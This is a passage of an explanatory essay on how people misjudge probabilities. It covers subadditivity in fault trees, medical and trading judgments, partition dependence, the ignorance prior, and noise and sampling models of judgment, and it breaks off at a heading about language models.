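People often judge how common something is by its availability, which is how easily examples come to mind. This works well unless something is easy to remember for reasons other than being common. In one survey that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged homicide to be about as frequent a cause of death as stroke, although stroke killed roughly eleven times as many people. A pruned fault tree could have a similar effect, because a reader who sees the word "battery" thinks of battery trouble but has no prompt to think of a broken starter.

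Some causes could belong to more than one branch. Suppose a car fails to start because a cable between the battery and the starter has worked loose. If the tree includes both branches, someone might file this under "starting system". If that branch is missing, they may file it under "battery" rather than "all other problems". The residual is then too small even though the person remembered the loose cable and gave it its proper weight. Part of the apparent error would come from how the tree's designer drew the categories.

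The credibility explanation is that people may assume a competent designer would give each major cause its own branch and leave only minor ones for the residual. If so, they are being sensible when they give the residual a low probability, and the experimenters have misled them by deleting major causes. This is the most charitable of the three explanations, and it resembles the suspicion that participants take a question as a hint.

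To separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story for the tree was. They also had people think of causes for the fault, which isolates availability, and sort causes into categories, which reveals ambiguity. They concluded that biased availability is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity made matters worse wherever designers could not remove it from the causes or the categories. Participants had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree contains, but credibility accounted for none of the shortfall in the residual.

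That last finding counts against the idea that people neglect the residual because they trust the list. It also suggests that warning readers about the list's quality would not be enough, since readers who distrust a list still have to think of what is missing. The ambiguity result makes the fault-tree figures harder to interpret, though, because some of the 33 points missing from the students' residual may belong to causes they remembered but put in a neighbouring branch.

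### Doctors and possibilities they cannot have forgotten

The house officers who assessed the actress with abdominal pain underestimated the residual less than the mechanics did. In that study by Redelmeier and colleagues, the house officers gave "none of the above" on the short list 72% of the probability that the long list implied. The mechanics gave their residual 49% of the probability it should have received, and the students gave theirs 30% and 37%.

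This does not prove that doctors are better than mechanics at allowing for missing causes. The short list left out appendicitis, such a familiar cause of pain in the lower right abdomen that few doctors could have failed to notice it was missing. Yet doctors still gave gastroenteritis nearly twice the probability on the short list as on the long one.

Redelmeier and colleagues allow that the long list may have reminded doctors of diseases they had overlooked. They explain the heart attack study differently, because a physician judging whether a man will live for more than ten years cannot have forgotten that he might die sooner. They attribute the 164% total to attention, since the question makes one period more prominent than the others.

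Three of the four outcomes in that study were ways of surviving the hospital stay, and the Tel Aviv physicians' judgments of these three add up to 150%. The Toronto students, who judged survival as one outcome, gave it 78%. They rated death in hospital only 7 percentage points more likely than the physicians did, which is far too little to explain the gap between 150% and 78%.

The heart attack study is also the only one of the four medical studies with an outside benchmark. All four groups of physicians gave estimates above the published frequencies. Those frequencies describe groups of patients, and a man with no complications and an unremarkable medical history might do better than most, so some of the estimates may have been less mistaken than they look. But they cannot all have been right, because their total was 64 points too high.

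In the brain-scan study, the short version mentioned only sinusitis, which does not normally call for a scan. The long version added inflammation of blood vessels in the brain, lupus affecting the brain, an infection inside the skull and bleeding beneath the brain's outer covering. If the researchers split the 148 medical students evenly, about nine more students recommended a scan in the group that read the long version than in the group that read the short one.

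Nobody knows which group of students made the better decision. The longer list may have prompted unnecessary scans, or the shorter one may have led students to neglect a dangerous condition. The participants were fourth-year medical students, so the study is weak evidence about experienced doctors.

### Options traders

Unlike these groups, options traders have to put a price on their judgments for a living. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price, so its value depends on how likely the share is to end up above or below that price. Traders are therefore a good group for testing whether expertise and financial incentives are enough to make probability judgments consistent.

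Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996), in *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, asked professional traders to price two kinds of prospect. The traders priced prospects with known chances at their expected value, so a 30% chance of $100 would be worth $30. The other prospects depended on the future prices of various stocks, and the traders had to judge the chances themselves. Their prices for these violated expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty.

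In these violations, an event added more to a price when it made an impossible payment possible, or a possible payment certain, than when it made a possible payment more likely. Fox and his co-authors attribute this to subadditive probability judgments.

An invented example shows how one leads to the other. Suppose a contract pays $100 if a share ends the month in a given price range, and a trader judges the probability of each range separately:

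| Range | Judged probability |
|---|---|
| Low | 30% |
| Middle | 30% |
| High | 55% |
| Total | 115% |

If the trader's judgments also satisfy binary complementarity, "low or middle" gets 45%, because "high" gets 55%, and "low or high" gets 70%, because "middle" gets 30%. The trader would pay $30 for a contract on the middle range alone. Adding the middle range to a contract on the low range would raise the price from $30 to $45, which is only $15 more. But adding it to a contract on both the low and high ranges would raise the price from $70 to $100, which is $30 more.

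A rival could exploit such prices by selling this trader all three single-range contracts for $115 and paying back only $100, whatever the share did. The traders' difficulty lay in judging the probabilities. They were probably not careless or bad at arithmetic, since they priced known chances accurately. Koehler and colleagues cite both the traders and the physicians as experts whose probability judgments for all the possibilities total more than 100%.

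The result concerns individual traders and does not show that stock markets misprice options in the same way. A trader who spots inconsistent prices can profit by trading against them, which tends to make them consistent again. The study also tests whether prices are consistent with each other, not whether they are correct. Each share eventually has an actual price, but we cannot tell from a single outcome whether its probability was 30% or 25%.

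### Causes that specialists left out of real analyses

In the experiments, the researchers deliberately removed causes from the list. Slovic and colleagues also collect cases in which specialists overlooked a cause and an accident later exposed it. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, designers had intended the five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core to work independently. But the electrical cables for several safety systems ran close together, so a single fire damaged all five. Early DC-10 airliners failed because nobody had realized that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems.

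Accidents like these show that specialists do omit serious causes. They can't show how often, because a collection of accidents leaves out the analyses that missed nothing important. Overall failure rates are more informative, since they count failures from every cause, including causes no one had thought of. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 dams fails when its reservoir first fills, and that engineers typically did not calculate a probability of failure for new dams. The Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, and a congressional committee blamed the engineers' unwarranted confidence that they had solved the problems they met during construction.

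Seven internationally known engineers specializing in soil and foundations predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each also gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. If each range had really had a 50% chance, and the errors were independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. But the engineers were estimating one quantity, so the result shows that they were overconfident, not that they missed because they had left out a cause.

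A fuller list may also mislead the people who read it. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who tries to reassure an audience about nuclear waste by going through every improbable way it could escape. The listeners may leave more worried than they came, because they had not realized that so many things could go wrong. The public can therefore be too afraid of accidents that are easy to imagine, just as experts can overlook dangers that are hard to imagine. Slovic and colleagues do not think this settles whether supporters or opponents of nuclear power judged its risks more accurately.

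## How the number of listed options pulls judgments toward equal shares

When Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch of their fault tree into two, people attributed about 30% more failures to the same problems. They may have started by giving every branch they saw an equal share. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that people generally treat lists of possibilities this way. A person who sees n cases starts by giving each a probability of 1/n, which Fox and Clemen call the ignorance prior, and then adjusts too little for what they know. Their answers therefore change when someone divides the same possibilities into a different number of cases, an effect called partition dependence.

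Equal shares are a natural choice for someone who knows nothing that distinguishes the cases. The principle of insufficient reason, an old rule associated with the mathematician Laplace, recommends them. But the rule's answer depends on how someone lists the cases. If you know nothing about a stranger's car, you might give "red" a probability of 1/2, because the car is either red or not, or 1/4, because the car is red, black, white or some other colour.

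### A weighted average of equal shares and evidence

The account is easy to write as a formula:

P(case) = a × 1/n + (1 − a) × e

Here e is the probability that the person would give the case on the evidence alone, and a is the weight they put on equal shares. If a is 0, the list has no influence, and if a is 1, the person ignores the evidence and gives every case an equal share. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (Clemen and Ulu, 2008) uses a model of this kind, which adds a term for equal probabilities to the underlying support for an event.

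Suppose a train is late, and based on the evidence, the probability is 40% that bad weather is the cause and 60% that faulty equipment is. A person who puts a weight of 0.5 on equal shares first judges the probabilities of these two causes, then judges them again with bad weather split into three separate causes.

| Cause | Evidence alone | List of two causes | List of four causes |
|---|---|---|---|
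| Faulty equipment | 60% | 55% | 42.5% |
| Bad weather | 40% | 45% | – |
| Snow | 20% | – | 22.5% |
| Wind | 12% | – | 18.5% |
| Flooding | 8% | – | 16.5% |
| All bad weather | 40% | 45% | 57.5% |

Bad weather is now judged more likely than faulty equipment, although the evidence has not changed. It had one of the two entries on the short list and three of the four on the long one, so its equal share rose from 50% to 75%. With a weight of 0.5, its judged probability rose by half of that increase, or 12.5 points. The size of the shift depends only on the weight a and the number of entries. With a weight of 0.1, the same split would raise the judged probability by 2.5 points.

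The pull toward 1/n raises the judged probability of unlikely cases and lowers that of likely ones. If the evidence gives a case a 1% probability and the weight on equal shares is 0.2, a person will judge it at 4.8% on a list of five cases and 1.8% on a list of twenty. Someone given a short list can therefore greatly overestimate a rare possibility, even if they know all the relevant facts.

### How this differs from support theory

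In support theory, a packed description loses support because people forget some of its components or give them too little weight. The ignorance prior can affect judgments without either mistake. A person could remember snow, wind and flooding, weigh the evidence for each correctly, and still give bad weather a higher probability when it is listed as three options instead of one.

Many of the findings that support theory explains also fit the ignorance prior. Suppose separate groups each judge one case, and everyone thinks of just two possibilities, that the case is true or that it isn't. Everyone then starts from 1/2. If the evidence-based probabilities of the n cases add up to 100%, the judgments add up to

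total = a × n/2 + (1 − a)

For two cases, the total is 100% whatever the weight a. For four cases, it is 130% if a is 0.3. Both accounts therefore predict that judgments of a hypothesis and its negation will total 100%, and that separate judgments of more than two cases will total more than 100%. We can't use the 164% total from the physicians in Tel Aviv to determine which account is right.

The enhancement effect does favour support theory. In the formula above, the evidence doesn't affect the total, because the evidence-based probabilities always add up to 100%. Yet Koehler and colleagues found higher totals when a student's course fitted all four majors well than when it fitted none of them. The weighted average could match this only if people put more weight on equal shares when the evidence for every case is strong, and Fox and Clemen give no reason why they would.

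An experiment by Fox and Clemen points the other way. They asked people which business school would come top of the next *Business Week* ranking. People gave "a school other than Wharton" about the same probability as "Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg or Stanford or another school other than Wharton". But when each of these schools had its own branch and people judged the branches individually, the total was significantly higher. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe the experiment in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, a chapter of Zwick and Rapoport's *Experimental Business Research* (2005).

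The schools were obvious candidates, so the longer description probably didn't remind anyone of a possibility they had overlooked. If seeing the names had made the schools more salient, the longer description should still have received a higher probability. It didn't, which counts against both reasons support theory gives for an effect of naming. The 1997 version of the theory can explain the result through repacking, but it doesn't predict that people will repack here. The ignorance prior does predict the result, because the longer description still had only one entry to fill in.

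Kelly See, Fox and Rottenstreich removed the problem of missing cases in *Between Ignorance and Truth* (2006) by showing participants every kind of object they would later judge. The objects flashed on a screen, and each was a triangle, circle, square or diamond, and either gray or black. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb report that when participants later estimated how often each kind had appeared, their estimates leaned toward 1/4 for the shapes and toward 1/2 for the colours, although both sets of estimates were based on the same objects.

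### Two questions about Sunday

A question can suggest a number of cases without listing any. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), Fox and Rottenstreich asked some University of Chicago undergraduates for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week. They asked others for the probability that the week's highest temperature would occur on Sunday. The first wording suggests two cases, since Sunday either will or won't be hotter than the other days. The second suggests seven, one for each day. The median answers were 30% and 15%, respectively, and the second is close to 1/7.

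Under support theory, the second wording could strengthen the alternative by bringing the other six days to mind, but the particular numbers people chose are harder to explain. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) summarizes the original answers to the Sunday question and two others like it, about a lacrosse league and the stock market. Among people whose wording suggested many cases, 49% gave the equal share for that number of cases, as did 19% of people whose wording suggested two. The answer 1/2 was given by 8% of the first group and 19% of the second.

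Fox and Rottenstreich also tested whether the second kind of wording just makes any event sound less likely. They asked how likely it was that the warmest day of the week would be a weekday, a question for which thinking of more cases should produce a higher answer. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so thinking of seven cases gives 71%, while thinking of two gives 50%. As predicted, the average answer was higher with the seven-case wording (72%) than with the two-case wording (61%).

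The samples were small. 94 people answered the first three questions, and 42 answered the one about weekdays. Ding and Feldman repeated four of the original studies with 603 American adults recruited online. They randomly assigned each person to one kind of wording, and everyone answered all the questions. Their study was a registered report, which means that reviewers approved the plan in advance. Peer Community in Registered Reports (2025), which ran the review, confirms that none of the data existed before it accepted the plan.

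The table shows the results for the five probability questions. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Event | Equal share with two cases / with more | Median with each wording | Effect size in 2025 | Effect size in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% / 14% | 24% / 15% | 0.25 | 0.55 |
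| Michigan wins a title in a seven-team lacrosse league | 50% / 14% | 20% / 15% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| IBM's share price rises more than those of 29 other large companies | 50% / 3% | 10% / 5% | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50% / 71% | 60% / 71% | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| An applicant gets one of 10 jobs for which 100 people applied | 50% / 10% | 70% / 50% | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The 2003 figures are rough because Ding and Feldman had to reconstruct them from brief published statistics, and the 0.55 covers the first three questions together. Even so, the effect was smaller in every row. The lacrosse result was significant in one test but not in another, and the IBM result was significant in neither.

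A related study had found that wording could also change choices. Participants chose between $10 for certain and $50 if a named company's shares rose more that day than those of 29 others. In 2003, 23% chose the gamble when its wording suggested two cases, compared with 11% when it suggested thirty. In Ding and Feldman's replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, showing no sign of an effect. The original study paid some participants according to their choices, while the replication paid everyone a fixed amount, so its participants had less reason to think about the gamble.

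For the IBM question, about 41% of people gave an answer close to 1/30 whichever wording they saw. Those who saw the two-case wording apparently still thought about all thirty companies. Earlier questions may also have reduced the difference between the wordings. Among people who answered the IBM question first, the averages for the two wordings were 22% and 14%, while those who answered it later showed no difference. Ding and Feldman put little weight on this result because only one of their two tests met the stricter standard they had set.

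Some details of the replication fit the account less well. If two-case wording makes people start from 1/2, it should produce more answers near 50%, but this increase was clear only for the two weather questions. In the question about the job applicant, answers near 50% were rare with either wording, and the median of 70% was far above both 1/2 and 1/10. Participants had read part of a recommendation letter that called her cheerful, bright and hardworking, though somewhat set in her ways. They seem to have relied much more on the letter than on any count of cases, although the wording still affected their answers.

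Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful because they found the predicted effect in three of the four studies. They had not specified beforehand how to count the first study, in which two of the three questions produced the effect. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the outcome as mixed. Either way, the 2003 experiments probably overstated the effect of changing the wording.

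### Analysts, business students and what they knew

Fox and Clemen asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, academics and practitioners who ought to be hard to mislead, how large the society would be in five years. Half gave probabilities for five ranges, one of which was "more than 1,000". The other half saw "1,000 or less" as one range and four ranges above it. According to Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, the median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

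If the analysts had only counted entries, they would have answered 20% and 80%. If both groups had the same evidence and used the weighted average, their actual medians imply a weight of 0.25 on equal shares and an evidence-based probability of about 9%. The analysts therefore relied mostly on what they knew about their society, but dividing up the upper range more than doubled the median answer. Forgetting is unlikely to explain the difference, because the ranges in both versions covered every possible number.

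In another study, Fox and Clemen asked MBA students to judge how likely the NASDAQ and the Jakarta Stock Index were to close the year in each of four ranges. The students had been taught probability theory in their course. In one version, "4,000 or below" was a single range, and in the other it was split into three. As in Tversky and Koehler's study of family sizes, the students' telephone numbers determined which version they saw for each index, so the ranges gave no hint about where it would close.

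| Index | Median self-rated knowledge (0–10) | "4,000 or below" as one range | As three ranges | Implied weight on equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakarta | 0 | 25% | 75% | 1 |
| NASDAQ | 7 | 25% | 50% | 0.5 |

For the Jakarta index, the medians are exactly 1/4 and 3/4, as if the students had only counted ranges. Support theory could explain why the second figure is higher than the first, but it doesn't predict these particular values. The effect was half as large for the NASDAQ, which the students knew much more about.

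In the experiment with flashing shapes, See, Fox and Rottenstreich gave some participants more knowledge by showing the objects more often and for longer. The pull toward equal shares also became significantly weaker here, though it did not disappear. This is better evidence that knowledge reduces the pull than the comparison of the two indexes, which may differ in more than how much the students knew about them.

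There is less evidence on the effect of confidence. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb speculate that investors who feel able to predict returns move further from an even split. Confidence and knowledge often go together, so a study would have to separate the two to show that confidence itself matters.

*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that the number of cases a question suggests influences untrained people even when they give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single one. Someone who knows nothing about an event could avoid this influence by giving a range from 0% to 100%, however many cases the question suggests.

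### Prices in prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens. A price of 65 cents for a $1 contract implies a probability of about 65%. Since traders can profit from inconsistent prices, one might expect a market to correct a bias that individuals share.

Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, tested this with two experiments and two sets of data from real markets. In the laboratory, 192 people traded contracts on financial, sporting and weather events. The researchers divided the possible values of each event into four intervals, then merged the two lowest for one group of traders and the two highest for another, so each group traded three contracts.

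The Journalist's Resource, which summarizes the study, gives the temperature in the German city of Münster as an example. One group priced "20 to 23.9 degrees" at 0.354 and "24 degrees or above" at 0.496, a total of 0.85. The other group priced the combined range, "20 degrees or above", at 0.707. Across all the events, this gap averaged 0.267 for finance, 0.229 for sports and 0.149 for weather.

If traders had ignored the evidence and priced every contract equally, the two separate intervals would have cost 2/3 in total and the merged one 1/3, a gap of 0.33. Under the weighted-average formula, the observed gaps correspond to weights of about 0.8, 0.7 and 0.45 on equal shares. The largest gap was for finance, where Ding and Feldman found no effect, so their result is unlikely to mean that financial judgments are immune. They changed only the wording of a question, while Sonnemann and colleagues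 changed the number of contracts.

The two groups of traders were in separate markets, so nobody could profit by buying "20 degrees or above" in one and selling its two halves in the other. The experiment shows that trading within a market doesn't remove the bias when everyone sees the same intervals, but it didn't test whether the bias would survive if traders could move between markets with different intervals.

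In the second experiment, 456 players bet on the 2006 basketball playoffs and football World Cup over several weeks. For example, some players could bet on the Miami Heat winning 4–7 games or 8–11 games, while others had a single range of 4–11. The effect also appeared in the players' own probability judgments, which added up to more for the separate ranges than for the merged range, by a median of 20 percentage points for basketball and 15 for football.

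Outside the laboratory, the researchers examined 153 markets in which Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs let traders bet on economic statistics. The prices predicted the statistics adequately but were biased toward equal probabilities for all the listed outcomes. The researchers also studied 6.3 million starts in horse races between 1992 and 2001. Bettors tend to overrate long shots, and they did so more in races with fewer horses. The ignorance prior predicts this, because an equal share is 20% in a field of five but only 9% in a field of eleven. If bettors gave equal shares a weight of 0.1, a horse with a 5% chance on the evidence would seem to have a 6.5% chance in the smaller field and 5.4% in the larger one.

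Researchers did not randomly assign horses to races or choose the banks' intervals, so these two results could have other causes. Sonnemann and colleagues accept that a specialized theory might explain any one of their four studies, but argue that no alternative theory explains all of them. This reasonably supports the ignorance prior as the simplest explanation, though the four patterns may have different causes. The two experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers decided how to divide the outcomes.

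### Dividing things other than probability

People also lean toward equal shares when they divide money or importance. In a 1988 study that Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe, business students assigned weights to the things that mattered in a future job. One group gave job security a weight of 0.30. Another group saw job security split into two entries and gave 0.20 to the stability of the firm and 0.24 to personal job security, a total of 0.44.

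Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler found a similar pull toward equal shares when they asked university employees how they would invest their retirement savings. Employees who could choose between a stock fund and a bond fund put an average of 54% into stocks. When the choice was between a stock fund and a mixed fund that was half stocks, they put 46% into the stock fund, so 73% of their money was in stocks overall. They could see both funds, so forgetting the options can't explain why they split the money almost evenly.

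## How noise and memory can produce the same pattern

People who start from equal shares can give totals above 100% without neglecting any of the possibilities. Random mistakes can have the same effect. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Fintan Costello and Paul Watts argue that people follow probability theory when they estimate probabilities, but work from memories they sometimes misread. Their model has no packed descriptions or discounted residuals, yet it predicts that people's estimates for the parts of an event will add up to more than their estimate for the whole.

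Random errors usually cancel out in a large average, but they don't here because, when an event is rare, people have few chances to miss a real case and many chances to count a false one.

### Misread memories

Suppose someone estimates how often it snows by going through 100 remembered days, 10 of which were snowy, and has a 5% chance of misreading each day. On average, they will miss half a snowy day and count 4.5 of the other 90 days as snowy, giving a total of 14 snowy days and an estimate of 14%.

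If p is the true share of memories that contain the event, and d is the chance of misreading any one of them, then

average judgment = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

A probability of 50% stays at 50%, while lower probabilities rise and higher ones fall. Average judgments can only range from d to 1 − d.

Costello and Watts assume that people judge "snowy or windy" in the same way as "snowy", by checking each remembered day once. If an event has a true probability P and consists of n parts that don't overlap, the model gives

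sum of the parts = (1 − 2d)P + nd

whole = (1 − 2d)P + d

difference = (n − 1)d

Each judgment adds d, so judging n parts separately adds it n times instead of once. With d at 0.05, people will on average judge an event with a probability of 50% correctly. If the event is split into five parts of 10% each, they will judge each part at 14% on average, for a total of 70%. With ten parts of 5% each, the total is 95%.

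Binary complementarity still holds, because each misreading that adds a case to one side takes a case from the other:

(1 − 2d)p + d + (1 − 2d)(1 − p) + d = 1

For n cases that cover every possibility, the total is 1 + (n − 2)d. The ignorance prior gives the same total when each person thinks of two cases and puts a weight of 2d on equal shares. Therefore, we can't tell from the totals alone whether people start from 50% or are pulled toward it by misread memories.

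### Adding and subtracting judgments of the weather

Costello and Watts looked for combinations of judgments in which the errors should cancel. One uses the addition rule, by which P(cold) + P(windy) − P(cold and windy) − P(cold or windy) = 0. The noise model adds one d for each of the first two judgments and subtracts one for each of the last two, so the average should still be zero.

They tested this on 83 people's estimates of how often various kinds of weather occur in Ireland. When the researchers combined the answers, the errors almost disappeared, and the average was 0.66 on a 100-point scale. Yet in 49% of cases, the same people broke the rules of probability by judging a combination such as "cloudy and cold" more probable than one of its parts.

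Another experiment, with 66 students, tested how the excess grows with the number of parts. When the researchers split an event in two, the estimates for the parts added up to 22.5 to 26.5 points more than the estimate for the whole, depending on the split. When they split "A or B" into three parts, the excess was 48.7 points, close to the predicted doubling. Support theory allows for an excess in both cases but doesn't predict that it will double.

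The fit is less exact than the averages suggest. In the second experiment, the addition-rule combination averaged −3.9 and another combination averaged +3.8, though both should have been zero. Costello and Watts report a combined average of −0.01, which is so close to zero partly because these two deviations cancelled. A later version of their model allows extra noise in questions that contain "and" or "or", which can account for small deviations like these.

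An excess of about 25 points also implies that d is 0.25, which means people misread one memory in four. This seems high for familiar weather, although Costello and Watts use d for noise from any source, not just faulty recall.

The model can fit the causes-of-death example with much less noise. The three parts exceeded the whole by 15 points, so 2d is 0.15 and d is 0.075. Removing the noise gives natural causes a probability of about 59%, whether we start from the single judgment or from the sum of the three parts.

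The Tel Aviv physicians' judgments are harder to explain. Their average judgments of four outcomes totalled 164%, which requires a d of 0.32. With that much noise, no average should be below 32%, but the averages were 14% for death in hospital and 26% for death within a year of leaving. An average of 14% requires a d of at most 0.14, and then the total can't exceed 128%. Only about 13 physicians judged each outcome, so chance may explain some of the gap, but a single level of noise fits these answers poorly.

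Binary complementarity also has exceptions. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* calculates from earlier data that judgments of a hypothesis and its negation totalled 91.6% on average. Neither symmetrical noise nor support theory can explain this shortfall from 100%.

### Hedging after a few samples

*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) derives nearly the same averages without assuming that people misread anything. In its model, people remember or imagine a few cases, then make their estimates less extreme because a small sample is unreliable. For example, someone who has seen only one throw at a fairground coconut, which hit, should not conclude that every throw will hit.

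The model represents this caution with a prior, which is a belief about the probability before the person considers any cases. The prior works as if the person had already seen β cases in which the event happened and β in which it didn't. If S of the N sampled cases contain the event, the judgment is

(S + β) / (N + 2β)

With β at 1, a single successful throw gives 2/3 instead of 100%. On average, the judgment is

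N/(N + 2β) × p + β/(N + 2β)

This matches the noise model's average if d equals β/(N + 2β). If β is 1 and a person considers 18 cases, d is 0.05, so the five parts of 10% again total 70%. With the same β, the weather experiment's d of 0.25 would mean that people considered only two cases.

In the noise model, the excess is a side effect of error, whereas in the Bayesian sampler it comes from hedging, which is sensible because hedged estimates are usually closer to the truth than raw proportions from a small sample. But Zhu and colleagues accept that people don't hedge as well as they could. Someone who uses the same prior for "cold", "cold and windy" and "cold and not windy" holds inconsistent beliefs, and a better prior would keep the judgments consistent on average.

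The prior can also explain the pull toward equal shares. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) extends it to questions that suggest more than two cases. If there are M cases and the prior adds β to each, the average judgment after N samples puts a weight of Mβ/(N + Mβ) on 1/M. This is the same weighted average as in the ignorance prior account, but the model also predicts that the weight falls as people draw on more samples. The MBA students' weight of 0.5 for the NASDAQ's four ranges corresponds to four samples if β is 1. Their weight of 1 for the Jakarta index, about which they knew almost nothing, corresponds to no samples. The original noise model pulls every answer toward 50%, so it can't explain why people give answers near 1/7 when a question brings seven days to mind.

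### When frost makes ice likely

The two models differ most clearly on conditional probabilities, such as the probability that a day is icy if it is frosty. In the noise model, people count the days they remember as frosty, then work out what share of those they also remember as icy. They can misread both whether a day was frosty and whether it was icy. In the Bayesian sampler, people think only of frosty days and hedge their estimate once.

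Suppose 10% of days are frosty, 10% are icy and 8% are both, so the true probability of ice given frost is 80%. With d at 0.05, the Bayesian sampler predicts an average judgment of 77%, and the noise model predicts about 55%. The noise model's prediction is lower because, under that model, nearly a third of the days the person remembers as frosty were not frosty.

Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people in England about two pairs of closely related descriptions, "icy" and "frosty", and "normal" and "typical". They combined the answers into eight sums that should average zero under the noise model. Seven differed reliably from zero, in the directions the Bayesian sampler predicts. The Bayesian sampler also best fit the average answers of 40 participants, compared with 18 for the noise model.

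In another experiment, 84 people judged less closely related pairs, such as "cold" and "rainy". The sums were near zero, which both models allow, and the Bayesian sampler fitted the averages of 52 people best. When Zhu and colleagues fitted individual answers, the noise model did better if they allowed for larger samples. They also point out that the noise model would match the sampler's averages if people recalled only frosty days. The experiments therefore favour one way of judging conditional probabilities, but don't show whether people are hedging or making random errors.

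Further evidence comes from how much a person's answers vary when they judge the same thing repeatedly. The noise model in *Surprisingly Rational* predicts the same variation for every event. If people instead draw a few samples each time, their answers should vary most for probabilities near 50% and least for those near 0% or 100%, and a prior should narrow the whole range. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* reports that four experiments confirmed this narrowing.

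### Why wording can change what people remember

In both models, the judgment depends on the event, not on how it is described. The models can explain why separate judgments add up to too much, but not why "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" gets a higher probability than "homicide". To explain that, a model has to include an effect of the question's wording on which cases come to mind.

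One candidate explanation comes from MINERVA-DM, a model of memory that Dougherty and colleagues published in 1999. As Costello and Watts describe it, people count the memories that are similar enough to the event in the question. Some of these are false matches, so the count is too high. Separate judgments of several parts include more false matches than one judgment of the whole.

Opposite pairs are a difficult test for this model because false matches can only raise a judgment, while binary complementarity requires any error that raises one side to lower the other. Suppose someone remembers 100 deaths, 20 of them from cancer. They might count 25 as cancer because five others resembled it, and 85 as "not cancer" because five cancer deaths resembled something else. The two answers would total 110%. But when the medical students in Toronto judged the chances of surviving a hospital stay and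 of dying during it, their answers totaled 99%.

Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2016), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, propose that people judge an event's probability by moving from one possibility to another in their minds. They start with an example in the question, if there is one, and then think of another possibility. If it seems more probable than the current one, they move to it. If it seems half as probable, they move to it half the time and otherwise stay where they are. Their judgment is the share of steps they spend on possibilities that belong to the event.

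The starting point wouldn't matter if people could take unlimited steps. When they take only a few, a typical example starts them among probable cases and raises the judged probability, while an unusual example can lower it.

To test this, Dasgupta and colleagues told 59 people about one object in a scene they could not see, such as a pillow. Participants had 20 seconds to judge the probability that the scene contained another kind of object, such as one beginning with A. Some questions also named likely examples, such as an armchair or an alarm clock, followed by "any other object" beginning with that letter. Naming likely examples raised the average judgment, as predicted, but did not do so in a second experiment with 180 people.

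Time limits test the model more directly, because people in a hurry should take fewer steps and depend more on where they start. With a five-second limit, mentioning likely examples raised fast estimates more than slow ones. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned anyone to answer quickly, so the fast answers may have differed in other ways. When they gave people digits to remember during the task, the increase was not significantly larger than in the first experiment. Dasgupta and colleagues also cite experiments by Dougherty and Hunter (2003), in which subadditivity shrank when people had more time.

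The number of steps is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian sampler. The best fit to the first two experiments with hidden objects used 230 steps. With 230 independent samples and β at 1, d would be only about 0.4%, far too little to explain the weather judgments. Steps and independent samples aren't directly comparable, because many steps return to the same possibility. But a theory that combines the two ideas still has to explain why people seem to use so much information in one task and so little in the other.

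In *Memory and Probability*, Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2023) model probability judgment using two features of memory, similarity and interference. A description brings to mind experiences that resemble it, but other experiences can interfere with recalling them. Unlikely events therefore get too much weight when a question cues them and too little when it doesn't. This could explain why residual categories receive such low probabilities, because "all other problems" doesn't resemble any particular breakdown, while "ignition system" does. Bordalo and colleagues report that experiments strongly supported the model's new predictions.

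### What noise leaves unexplained

The table compares support theory with the noise model and the Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler, which combines a prior with mental steps that depend on the starting point.

| Finding | Support theory | Noise model | Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts total more than the whole | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A hypothesis and its negation total about 100% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
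| Each extra part adds a similar amount | Allows it | Predicts it | Predicts it |
| Naming typical components raises a single judgment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naming unusual components lowers a single judgment | No | No | Yes |
| Answers lean toward 1/n | No | Only toward 1/2 | Yes |
| Totals rise when evidence fits every case | Yes | No | No |

The enhancement effect, in the last row, is support theory's clearest advantage. In the study of college majors, the noise model predicts the same total, 1 + 2d, for every course, unless people make more errors when the evidence is strong. The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler has the same problem if people draw the same number of samples each time.

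Noise doesn't explain the pruned fault trees either. If the students who saw the first pruned tree had misread a quarter of their memories and then scaled their answers to total 100%, they would have given "all other problems" about 32%, but they gave it 14%. The noise model applies to cases that people check, so it explains little when people never think of a missing branch.

Several of these processes may operate at once. Support theory and the memory models can explain which possibilities people overlook, while noise or hedging can inflate the sum of their probability estimates even when they consider every possibility.

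### The same rules in language models

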